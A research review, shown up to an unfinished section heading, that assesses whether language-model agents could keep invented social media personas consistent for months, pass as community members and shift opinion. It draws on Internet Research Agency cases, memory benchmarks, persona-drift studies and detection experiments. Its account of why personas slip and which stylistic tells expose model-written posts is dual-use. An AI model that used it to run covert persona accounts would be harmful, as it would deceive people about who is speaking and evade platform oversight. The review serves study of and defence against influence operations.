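# Whether large language models could run long-lived persona accounts that build trust and then shift opinion on social platforms

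## The question and its human precedents

A persona account is a social media account that presents an invented person as real, with a name, photograph, opinions and posting history. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up such accounts and chooses their aims. Many persona accounts belong to an influence operation, an organised attempt to change opinion that deceives people about who is behind it. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations by their full or partial reliance on covert activity, so an operation that spreads only true statements can still qualify.

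Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behavior, for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. A persona account working alone would not meet this definition. Meta's policy page, *Inauthentic behaviour*, applies the rule regardless of content or ideology.

Until recently, a person had to write a persona's posts. A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text in response to input, can now write them. Software can also connect the model to a website. The combined system, called a language-model agent, can read, post and act over many steps without a person directing each one. The question is whether such an agent could run a persona account for months, fit into a community, earn its members' trust and then shift their opinions.

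This is really six claims, and each can hold or fail without the others:

1. The account keeps one identity. The job, family and opinions it mentions in month six agree with those in month one.
2. It passes as a member. Regulars take its posts for those of a person like themselves.
3. It earns trust, meaning that people give its opinion some weight and do not merely tolerate it.
4. It changes individual minds, and the change outlasts the conversation.
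5. It moves the community. Enough people shift, or enough believe that others have shifted, to alter what the group thinks or treats as normal.
6. It survives. Neither the platform, the moderators nor a suspicious user removes it before the rest has happened.

If an account had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each link, given that the earlier ones had held, it would complete all six about 26 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent is invented, but it illustrates why good evidence on one link, which is what most experiments supply, tells us little about whether the whole chain would hold. An operator running a hundred accounts may still succeed after losing most of them, as long as the discovery of one does not expose the rest.

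### The Internet Research Agency

People have already run such accounts by hand. The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary citizens of the United States, Germany and other countries. Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, began with 3,841 Twitter accounts that a US House committee had listed as the agency's. They excluded accounts that were inactive or posted mostly in languages other than English, along with a few that looked unrelated. They then read the remaining 1,133 accounts' tweets from June 2015 to December 2017 and sorted the accounts into five types.

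| Type | Accounts | Tweets | What the accounts posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | Nativist and populist messages, support for Donald Trump, attacks on moderate Republicans |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | Messages about racial, sexual and religious identity, many in the manner of Black Lives Matter; attacks on Hillary Clinton |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | Mostly links to genuine local news, under names such as @TodayPittsburgh |
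| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Entries in Twitter word games, some harmless and some political |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | An invented story about contaminated turkeys at Thanksgiving 2015 |

Few of these accounts were fully developed characters. Most of the Right Trolls gave little identifying information beyond a profile picture, typically of an attractive young woman. Linvill and Warren compare the whole effort to a factory with interchangeable parts, which is very different from patiently building up one trusted persona.

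Single accounts did mix ordinary and political posts, though. Dawson and Innes (2019), in *How Russia's Internet Research Agency Built its Disinformation Campaign*, put the ratio at very roughly 80 to 20, with the ordinary posts echoing the interests of the person the account claimed to be. They also describe "narrative switching", in which operators began with mundane subjects and turned political later, or moved abruptly from one political position to another. One German account spent the summer of 2016 praising Chancellor Angela Merkel and insulting the anti-immigration party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). It then posted nothing for ten months, during which its operator deleted 80 per cent of its tweets. In September 2017 it declared support for the AfD. It had seventy-five followers when it resumed posting, so very few people could have noticed the change.

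Linvill and Warren saw almost no accounts move between their types, but they had excluded the German accounts. Some English-language accounts had broken histories too. According to Inkstick's *How to Spot a Russian Troll*, one right-wing account with nearly 9,000 followers reappeared in August 2017 as "southlonestar2" with all but thirty-five of its tweets gone. In cases like these, the operators removed the evidence of an earlier identity instead of keeping one identity throughout.

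Follower counts are weak evidence of trust for a similar reason. Dawson and Innes checked sixty-nine IRA accounts and found that forty-one had followed and then unfollowed other users in bulk to gain followers in return, and thirteen had bought followers.

*Engaging with others*, a study of the same Twitter campaign, divides the activity of the Left and Right Trolls into three periods. At first the operators replied often to prominent users in the circles they wanted to join. These replies fell from about 15 per cent of an average account's output to below 5 per cent over its first thousand tweets. During a growth period that lasted until August 2016, the accounts gained followers while posting a roughly even mix of their own tweets and retweets of outsiders. From the autumn of 2016 until May 2017, more than 90 per cent of their output was retweets of outsiders, most of them fairly small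 accounts that already held matching views.

In that last period, after a year or more of building personas, the agency used them mainly to amplify real people who already agreed with them, and rarely to persuade anyone. Consistent with this, Linvill and his co-authors found that users who replied to IRA accounts were overwhelmingly supportive, especially when the account posed as a member of their own ideological camp. The precedent therefore offers fair evidence that invented people can pass as members of a group, but much less evidence on whether they can change other members' minds.

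### Jenna Abrams

The best-known IRA persona was Jenna Abrams, supposedly a sharp-tongued young American woman. Staff created her Twitter account in 2014 and gave her a website, a blog, an email address and a fundraising page. The Daily Beast's *Jenna Abrams, Russia's Clown Troll Princess, Duped the Mainstream Media* exposed the account in November 2017, by which time it had about 70,000 followers.

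Xia, Lukito and colleagues coded 2,894 of the account's tweets from January 2015 to August 2017 in *Disinformation, performed* (2019). Greetings, small talk, "personal life" and hashtag games made up 12.5 per cent of the tweets, news 13 per cent, questions and polls for followers 7.9 per cent, and holidays, celebrities and other American popular culture 5.3 per cent. A tweet could count in more than one group. The operators held at least three question-and-answer sessions with followers. They also tried to get the account noticed by replying to other users, often news organisations or well-known politicians, and 83 per cent of these replies date from 2015.

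#isis and #obama were already among the account's most frequent hashtags in 2015, which suggests that political content took up a growing share of the tweets and became sharper, but was never absent. The Daily Beast instead describes an account that began with jokes and turned to divisive politics once it had an audience. Xia and colleagues argue that the two kinds of material depended on each other, since a likeable character made the partisan messages easier to accept and fluency in conservative talking points marked the character as one of the group.

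More than thirty news outlets quoted the account, often for nonpolitical jokes. Its most notorious tweet, in April 2016, claimed that the American Civil War was about money and not slavery. One journalist's rebuttal received over 65,000 retweets. Much of the tweet's exposure therefore came from people sharing the correction, who can hardly be counted as persuaded. Xia and colleagues did not measure whether the account changed anyone's opinion. They also chose it because it was exceptionally successful, so it shows the best a human team could manage rather than the average.

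### What it cost

The agency employed hundreds of people, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, and had separate departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. In July 2016 more than eighty employees worked on the project aimed at the United States. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Holt (2018) cites internal accounts that record spending of about $12 million in 2016 and proposed budgets of more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018. These sums covered all of Project Lakhta, the wider Russian effort to which the IRA belonged. The project also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and the European Union, so the American personas cost an unknown fraction of the total.

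Dawson and Innes drew on press interviews in which former employees described the work. An operator on Twitter typically ran about ten accounts and had to tweet at least fifty times a day. One source spoke of 135 comments in a twelve-hour shift. Few of the staff believed in the work, many were students, and turnover was high. Turnover is a problem for a persona because each new employee inherits a character that somebody else made up. People under quotas also cut corners. Sixteen accounts had biographies filled with quotations from Orwell, Shakespeare and other famous writers, and the repetition later helped investigators link the accounts.

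The Left and Right Trolls as a group spent about a year on introduction and growth before the agency used them for amplification. The Abrams account was more than a year old when it posted its most notorious tweet.

### The claim that AI removes these limits

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, argues that AI can help operators overcome the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits" of human work. Cost is mostly wages. Cadence is how often, and for how many hours, staff can post. Iteration is how quickly they can try a message, see how people react and revise it.

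The article centers on the malicious AI swarm, a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions. The agents keep persistent identities and memory; coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content; adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies; operate with minimal human oversight; and can work across several platforms. Persistent identity and memory are most relevant to a long-lived persona, because staff turnover does not disrupt an agent that retains a usable record of its own past. Schroeder and colleagues expect such agents to embed themselves in communities over long periods, gradually shift the discussion, and manufacture synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree when one operator controls all the accounts.

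Much of this is forecast, and the article is fairly open about that. It sets out to separate documented trends from projections, and says that an adversary "could" operate thousands of personas and that swarms "may" come to optimise themselves. The condition about minimal oversight is probably the hardest to meet for months on end, since mistakes go uncorrected when nobody checks the agent. An operation in which models draft the posts and employees choose among them would save a good deal of labour but would not meet the definition.

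Labour may also not have been what held the IRA back. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from the agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the lack of an effect on votes need not mean that it failed. The five types of account in Linvill and Warren's data produced about 1.86 million tweets, and an operator with that much text and such a narrow audience may not need more text. Cheaper and steadier personas would help with identity and with passing as a member, and perhaps with trust, since an agent has time to answer everyone, but it is unclear whether they would help with the later links.

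### How far an operation spreads

Investigators who uncover a live operation can seldom tell how it affected people's beliefs, because they do not know what the operator wanted, they usually arrive midway, and many other things influence opinion at the same time. Nimmo therefore proposed measuring something they can observe: whether a message spreads beyond where the operator planted it. A message has spread when authentic engagement (replies, shares and follows from real users rather than the operation's own accounts) carries it to a new audience. The resulting Breakout Scale has six categories.

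A Category One operation stays on one platform and inside one community. Nimmo's examples include a 2017 Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours. An operation is in Category Two if its message spreads to new communities but stays on one platform, or if the operator plants the message on several platforms and it spreads on none of them. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon was an example of the second case. It had hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only other members of the network reacted to its posts.

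In Category Three, the message breaks out on several platforms but has not yet reached the mainstream press. Operations seldom stay there long, because anything that spreads so widely tends to attract reporters. An operation reaches Category Four once traditional media carry its message. Nimmo's examples include an article about a Jenna Abrams tweet on Kim Kardashian. Category Five requires amplification by a celebrity, which in Nimmo's usage includes politicians. He cites a 2016 campaign speech in which Donald Trump repeated a debunked claim about Google that the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted two weeks earlier.

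Category Six, the top category, is for operations that trigger a policy response or some other concrete action, or that call for violence. The Russian theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016 reached it when the party's chair resigned. Two opposing rallies that the IRA organised in Houston in May 2016 also reached it, because the agency had invited one side to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people turned up on that side, against an estimated sixty counter-protesters, so an operation can reach the top category while achieving very little. Nimmo says that the scale approximates potential impact, and that an operation can move down it as well as up.

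The scale also has a more specific weakness in measuring slow persuasion inside one community. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* calls it appropriate for operations that seek virality but limited for others. A persona account that spent a year changing the beliefs of one forum's members, without posting elsewhere, would rank in Category One, alongside the Polish campaign that died within hours.

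## Keeping one identity consistent over months

Staff turnover made it hard for the Internet Research Agency to keep a persona consistent, and in some cases its operators deleted an account's history rather than stay consistent with it. Using a language model would avoid the problem of turnover, but the model does not by itself retain what it posted the day before.

### Why consistency is hard

A model's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, usually stay fixed once people start using it. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* that software must therefore store new information outside the model and supply it as text with later requests. Suppose a persona mentions a daughter in March. If the software does not include that post in the model's input in August, the model will write as if the persona had never mentioned her, and may well refer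 to a son instead.

A model also has a limited context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Current models accept between 200,000 and 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026). An account's own posts would fit easily, since five posts a day at 80 tokens each come to 72,000 tokens over 180 days. But the threads it read and answered would be many times longer, and a model does not always use the right sentence even when it is in the window.

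The description of the character has less influence on a model's output as other text accumulates around it. The output gradually departs from the character the model was given, which researchers call persona drift.

### Drift within a conversation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of how well a chatbot keeps following an instruction during a conversation. The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French. In each of eight rounds they swapped in a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer still followed the instruction, from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, followed its own instruction less and less and began to follow its partner's.

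Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1. The share that falls on the instruction is

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n),

where n is the number of tokens in the instruction and α(t,i) is the weight on token i at step t. In a smaller model of the same family, this share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The drop and the drift occurred together, which does not prove that one caused the other, and Li and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis.

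Newer models drift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several subject areas and tracked how far three models' internal activity moved from their usual assistant character. It moved little in conversations about coding and writing, but a long way in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in a long, real programming session and found drift across providers, starting early. Condensing the session's history did not reliably reset it. A single reminder restored the original character, although tests with control reminders suggested that almost any similar interruption might have helped.

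Both of these studies measured how far models moved from the default assistant, whereas a persona account needs the model to stay away from that default. A sarcastic persona, for example, could drift by becoming patient and helpful. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in models that play depressed patients, where the simulated patient tends to become cheerful after a few turns of counselling.

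Drift within a conversation probably matters less for a forum account than for a chatbot, because software can start a new session for each post. The persona description then never has to compete with months of accumulated text, but the session needs stored memory to include what the account has already said.

### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of consistency. *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of a persona's lines that agree with its original description. *Line-to-line consistency* is the share that contradict no earlier line. *Q&A consistency* is the share of questions about the persona for which the answer inferred from the dialogue so far still matches the description. They had three small open models play a student, a patient and a conversation partner in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns, which produced about 39,000 lines. A larger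 model judged consistency.

The scores could differ widely. As a conversation partner, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.62 on agreement with its description and 0.99 on agreement with its own earlier lines. This matters for a persona account because other users see its posts but never its description. An account that drifts from its description without contradicting itself may be useless to its operator but still believable to other users.

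Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for agreeing with the description. Agreement rose by 58.5 per cent in open conversation, 20.6 per cent for the student and 37.6 per cent for the patient, and it stayed high as the dialogues grew longer. They did not test agreement across separate sessions. They also warn that the measure treats identity as static and may penalise a reasonable change of mind.

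In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a harder test based on police interrogation. They asked connected follow-up questions, checked the answers against outside facts, and later repeated the opening questions. They put 50 questions, plus the repeats, to 63 real people and eight groups of ten persona agents. No group of agents matched the people's combined score.

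The two groups that relied on specially trained models, including Abdulhai and colleagues' own, scored lowest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models, because the five groups that relied on written descriptions or retrieval all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a newer commercial model. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to satisfy one measure of consistency without becoming consistent in general.

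Kim and colleagues' scoring also penalises evasive answers. That makes sense for a research interview, but it is normal for forum members to ignore personal questions. Few of them face fifty linked questions about their own lives in one sitting, so the test is a better guide to what a determined sceptic might find than to ordinary conversation.

### Profiles, retrieved memories and summaries

Software that gives an agent a memory usually combines a stored profile, a searchable archive and summaries. The profile holds fixed facts, such as age, job and family, and the model receives it with every prompt. The archive holds past posts and exchanges, from which the software retrieves the few that seem relevant to the current thread. The summaries condense older material to save space. Exposed influence operations have already used persistent memory files for their personas.

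Summaries lose detail, which can make an agent's recall less accurate. Fu and colleagues' agent keeps notes by topic, each linked to the original conversation. It answered 89.0 per cent of the questions in a standard memory test when it had access to both, 80.3 per cent without the conversations, and 86.0 per cent without the notes.

Retrieval can miss relevant parts of a long history. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces one case in which a user asks how many different doctors they have visited. The history contains 45 sessions and about 78,000 words, and the answer, three, has to be pieced together from three of those sessions. A basic system retrieved ten sessions, none of them among those three, and replied that the history recorded no visits to a doctor. A wider search found the right sessions, and the model then answered correctly. Nothing in the first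 set of results showed that relevant sessions were missing, and a persona could deny something it had posted months earlier for the same reason.

Retrieving more memories does not fully solve the problem. *PsyMemBehav* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict what real Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter users did next, given a profile and a selection of each user's past behaviour. Models did worse with too few memories because they lacked relevant history, and with too many because of repetition and noise.

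Facts that change cause a different problem. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reviews about a dozen memory systems and finds that many either overwrite the old fact or keep the old and new facts side by side. If a persona moves from Leeds to Bristol, overwriting leaves no record of its having lived in Leeds, while keeping both facts without dates means the model may pick either one. In tests from August 2024, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT overwrote important information as a chat went on, while another assistant, Coze, often failed to record facts the user mentioned only in passing.

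Errors can also persist in the memory. Zhu and Wu point out that some systems delete the original messages after extracting facts from them, so nobody can later correct a faulty extraction. Fu and colleagues' software checks that every note links to a real source, but it cannot check whether the note describes that source correctly. They list detecting such errors over months of updates as unfinished work.

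Unlike an honest assistant, a persona has an entirely invented biography, so the model will often have to make up a new detail when somebody asks. The software has to store each new detail and retrieve it when the subject comes up again, or the model may contradict it.

### Tests of memory across many sessions

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced LoCoMo, one of the two tests that have dominated this field, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave pairs of agents personas and timelines of life events, let them converse over up to 32 sessions, and had people correct the transcripts. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. According to the project's web page, the best models of the time were 56 per cent behind humans at answering questions about the conversations, and 73 per cent behind on questions about time.

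Wu and colleagues' LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. They test whether a model can find single facts, combine facts from several sessions, reason about dates, notice that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the chats don't contain the information. The shorter version, LongMemEval-S, attaches about 115,000 tokens of chat to each question, and the longer version attaches about 1.5 million. Scores on both tests have risen fast.

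| Test | What the system has to remember | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Two invented people's conversations over up to 32 sessions | 56% behind humans | 92.7% (Fu and colleagues); 93.6% (Zhu and Wu) |
| LongMemEval-S | About 115,000 tokens of a user's chats with an assistant | 60.6% (GPT-4o reading the whole history) | 90.2% (Fu and colleagues); 95.0% and 95.8% in two runs (Chanhnourack) |
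| BEAM-100K, questions on contradictions | 20 long conversations | not available | 23% to 52%, depending on the system (Fu and colleagues) |

The top LoCoMo scores cannot rise much further. Penfield Labs found errors in the answer key for 99 of the test's 1,540 questions, which would limit a perfect system to about 93.6 per cent. It also gave the automatic judge deliberately wrong answers that were vague but on topic, and the judge accepted 63 per cent of them. A vague answer like that might also satisfy a forum reader, but it is poor evidence that a system remembers details.

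Differences of a question or two between leading systems on LongMemEval-S mean nothing, because three verdicts changed when Chanhnourack had the same judge mark one set of answers twice. He also developed his system on the same 500 questions used to test it. Results depend heavily on the model and set-up. Given identical retrieved material, different configurations answered between 93 and 479 questions correctly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports only 58 to 66 per cent for its own memory system on two cheaper models. Zhu and Wu found a much smaller loss of accuracy, with a compact open model reaching 92.2 per cent at about a twentieth of the cost per query of their best configuration. The evidence therefore conflicts on how much accuracy is lost with cheaper models, which would matter to an operator with a hundred accounts.

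The LongMemEval questions most relevant to a persona are about what the assistant said earlier, and Fu and colleagues' system scored between 99 and 100 per cent on these. When somebody asks directly about something the account once wrote, and the answer is in a single past session, current software will nearly always find it.

Most forum posts do not directly ask a persona about its past, however. A persona that declared itself vegetarian in March must avoid praising a steakhouse in August, even if nobody in the thread has mentioned diet. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests whether a model follows a constraint implied by an earlier remark when the new question shares no wording with that remark. As the dialogues grew longer, recall of simple facts held steady and recall of events declined gradually, but performance on implied constraints collapsed. A long-lived persona mostly needs this kind of memory,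 which the headline scores barely measure.

The low scores in the last row of the table support the same conclusion. Some BEAM-100K questions require a system to handle conflicting statements in the history. The system that did best on those questions, at 52 per cent, had the lowest overall score of those compared, so strengthening this ability seems to have weakened others.

### A year on Chirper.ai

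All of these tests use questions and scripted histories. Chirper.ai is closer to real posting. It is a social platform resembling X on which every user is a language-model agent. Creators normally give each agent a backstory at setup, which averages 192 tokens. The agent keeps a memory of its past posts and actions, and chooses when to post, reply, like, search or follow. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, collected 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents, from April 2023 to May 2024.

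New agents wrote posts that bore some resemblance to their backstories, judged both by shared words and by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. That resemblance faded the longer the agents spent on the platform. Meanwhile, they grew more like the agents they were connected to, with similarity rising about sixfold over a year of connection.

Agents tended to follow others like themselves, so connected agents could be similar without influencing each other. Hashemi and Macy therefore compared each pair's similarity with how long the two had been connected. Similarity rose with time connected. They found the same rise when they separately analysed 4,805 agents that had never received a backstory, so matching backstories cannot explain it.

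An agent can change the subject without contradicting its backstory. One described as a pastry chef can post about politics for a year and never deny being a pastry chef. Real people seldom restate their biographies either. When Hashemi and Macy predicted an agent's political leaning from its backstory alone, they scored 64.2 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. Adding its neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score only to 69.2, so on politics these added fairly little information to the backstory.

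The cause of the convergence is also uncertain, as Hashemi and Macy acknowledge when they call their work descriptive. The agents may have influenced one another, or they may have drifted separately towards habits they all shared from training. The literature review in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument similar to the second explanation, that without a human partner a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. A forum full of people would push an agent in more varied directions, and the models of 2023 and 2024 were weaker than today's.

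If neighbours do pull an agent along, a persona account might pass more easily as a regular because it would sound more like one. But it would also drift toward the views its operator wants to change. Li and colleagues' chatbots did something similar on a small scale when they took up their partners' instructions. The same literature review cites Baltaji and colleagues' finding that telling agents to debate made their personas less stable, which could be a problem for an account that is eventually meant to argue.

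### How many slips in six months?

None of these studies followed one invented person through months of posting among real people and counted the contradictions, so any rate has to be a guess. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of posts contain a noticeable contradiction, meaning one that a reader would recognise on seeing both posts together. An account that makes five posts a day for 180 days makes 900 posts. If each post carries the same independent risk, the chance of no contradiction at all is

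(1 − 0.001)^900 ≈ 0.41,

or 41 per cent. The expected number of contradictions is 0.9.

A rate of 0.1 per cent is plausible. It would result if one post in fifty depended on remembering a personal fact and memory failed in 5 per cent of those cases. The 5 per cent is close to the error rate of the best LongMemEval-S systems, but the one in fifty is invented. The account's chance of a clean record is very sensitive to the rate, falling from 91 per cent at a rate of 0.01 per cent to practically zero at 1 per cent.

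The 41 per cent figure may still be misleading, most obviously because people rarely read old posts. A contradiction damages the persona only when somebody notices that two posts, perhaps months apart, conflict. If readers caught one contradiction in twenty, the account would have about a 96 per cent chance of getting through the 180 days without anyone noticing one. The Internet Research Agency's German account completely reversed its politics when it had seventy-five followers. But old posts stay up unless someone deletes them, and one suspicious member who reads through the history can find all the contradictions at once. All 900 posts also fit in a single context window, so a moderator could ask a language model to look for conflicts among them.

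People also contradict themselves. They misremember dates, exaggerate, change jobs and change their minds. Kim and colleagues left preferences and values out of their scoring because real people hold conflicting ones. People also disagree about what counts as inconsistent. Abdulhai and colleagues' human raters agreed with one another only about 70 per cent of the time. A contradiction exposes an account only if real members seldom make that kind of mistake, such as forgetting how many children they have rather than which year they moved house.

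The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but memory errors are not, because one false entry in a stored profile can produce a run of bad posts. If the average stays at 0.9 contradictions but they arrive in groups of three, an account has about a 74 per cent chance of a clean record, because the contradictions are concentrated in fewer accounts. Those accounts are also easier to catch. For example, if the persona had no children in March, three later posts about a son that contradict this attract more attention than one.

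The risk may also grow with time, because every new post has more earlier posts to conflict with. If the rate rose steadily from zero to 0.2 per cent over the first 180 days, the average would still be 0.1 per cent and the chance of no slips still 41 per cent. If it kept rising at the same pace, the chance of no slips in the next 180 days would be about 7 per cent. A six-month trial could therefore make an account look much safer than it would be over a year.

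A hundred personas that share one model and one memory system are likely to make similar mistakes. Investigators could use those mistakes to link the accounts, as they did with the agency's quotation-filled biographies.

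## Matching a community's tone and passing as human

A persona can keep its biography consistent for months and still sound like a chatbot. Passing as a member of a community depends on three abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is writing fluent text that a stranger would accept as human after reading a single passage. The second is matching a particular community's usual length, tone and slang. A polite, well-organised paragraph is fluent but would look odd in most Reddit threads. The third is being taken for a person by people who encounter the account repeatedly.

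Researchers measure fluency by showing people passages and counting how often they can tell whether a human or a model wrote each one. If half the passages are human, guessing scores 50 per cent. For community style, they may train a program called a classifier to separate a model's posts from members' posts. The closer its accuracy is to 50 per cent, the better the imitation. They may also hold back a real user's reply, have the model predict it, and calculate how similar the two are. To measure acceptance over repeated contact, they have to let people interact with the account, and such experiments have lasted minutes or days, not months.

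### Fluent text

Most people can barely tell fluent model text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers gave human-written and machine-written news almost identical scores. In the same study, open models with only 7 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o, so an operator does not need an expensive model to write passable prose.

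*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of people's ability to recognise AI content. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants in total, did not show with confidence that people do better than chance, but one study of chat partners found 85 per cent accuracy.

Averages also hide the few people who are very good at recognising model-written text. According to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), people who rarely or never use language models recognise their output poorly and are too confident about it. Five annotators who often used the models for writing did well, even when the researchers had paraphrased the text to disguise it. The group was small, and the researchers chose its members for their performance, but one such reader may be enough to raise suspicion in a community.

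In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised AI-written content as AI-written 58.6 per cent of the time when it was fake, but only 44.6 per cent of the time when it was truthful. A persona account would post mostly ordinary, truthful material in its early months, as the Internet Research Agency's accounts did, so readers would be less likely to recognise its posts as AI-written.

### Writing like the community

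Matching a particular community is harder. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, eight with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on writing one-sentence replies in the style of particular social media users. The researchers compared these with 20 real replies from each of 250 users on X, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. They used a classifier instead of a human judge, training it on equal numbers of human and machine replies and testing it on replies it had not seen.

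When the models worked from a written description of each user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. After the researchers tried several ways of making the models more like the real users, including further training, it was still right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Many of the clues were emotional. The models' replies differed from people's in how hostile they were, and on X and Reddit this became a more important clue after the adjustments.

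A more capable model may not solve the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model was no more humanlike than the small ones, and models trained to follow instructions, as most chatbots are, did worse than versions without that training. But the nine models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the 70 to 80 per cent figure does not establish a limit on what current models can do.

Pagan and colleagues also found a trade-off between sounding human and staying close to the meaning. They measured closeness with cosine similarity. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two replies with vectors *a* and *b* is

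cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Identical replies score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0. The models wrote 20 candidate replies to each message. The researchers then selected either the candidate closest in meaning to the real user's reply or the one a second classifier was most likely to misclassify as human.

| Platform | Median similarity to the real reply, choosing for meaning | Median similarity, choosing for human style |
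|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The two methods picked the same candidate only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. The replies that sounded most human seldom matched what the person had said.

This is a serious problem for a social scientist who wants to simulate real people, but probably a smaller one for an operator, whose invented persona has no true reply to match. The account's reply has to fit the thread and the persona's views. Similarity to one real user's answer is a poor measure of either, since two real users answering the same post would often score low against each other. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the human-sounding replies may also suit their context less well. That would matter to an operator, but the low similarity scores are not enough to show it.

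Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, studied what a model needs to know to predict a real user's comment. They tested three 8-billion-parameter models on 650 users in each of three languages: English and German on X, and Luxembourgish in the comments of the news site RTL. Each model received the post, either alone or with a short biography of the user, up to 29 of the user's earlier exchanges, or both. The table gives the average distance in meaning between Llama 3.1's predicted replies and the real ones in English, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

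| What the model knew about the user | Before training on other users' replies | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier exchanges | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

With only a biography and no training, the model wrote replies almost five times as long as the real ones, so a biography evidently does not teach a model how that kind of person posts. After training on other people's replies, the model did as well with no information about the user as the untrained model did with both kinds. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people on the platform generally reply, which a persona account needs more than it needs any one person's habits.

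In Luxembourgish, the same training corrected the length of the replies but moved their meaning further from that of the real ones, with the distance rising from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama. An account in a small language community might therefore look right at a glance but seem strange to anyone who read it closely. Schwager and colleagues caution that larger models may not have this weakness.

Their scores can also make a model look less convincing than it is. In one exchange, somebody complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user replied that this was the story of their life, while the trained model wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job." The prediction was poor, at a distance of 0.58, but plenty of real people would post it.

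People are worse than classifiers at spotting imitations of a community. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit threads beside generated threads of the same length and structure. Over 1,205 judgements, participants picked the real thread 61 per cent of the time. They were right 66 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and only 56 per cent against Llama 3 70B, although the models had simple instructions and no personas. Accuracy was highest for threads of eight comments and close to chance at sixteen, possibly because people lost concentration.

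Bouleimen and colleagues asked all the participants how they had recognised the models, then analysed the answers of the 58 who had scored at least 80 per cent. About half mentioned tone, especially missing sarcasm and humour. Others mentioned formality, too much agreement, and a lack of personal stories. These 58 may not have been especially skilled, because each participant made about six judgements. If all 203 had been equally good, luck alone would have put roughly 50 of them at 80 per cent or above. Still, the clues they named resemble the emotional differences that Pagan and colleagues' classifier detected.

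In a covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, the model tuned to the community's comments was less persuasive than the others, so sounding like a community does not guarantee influence over it.

### Live contact with people

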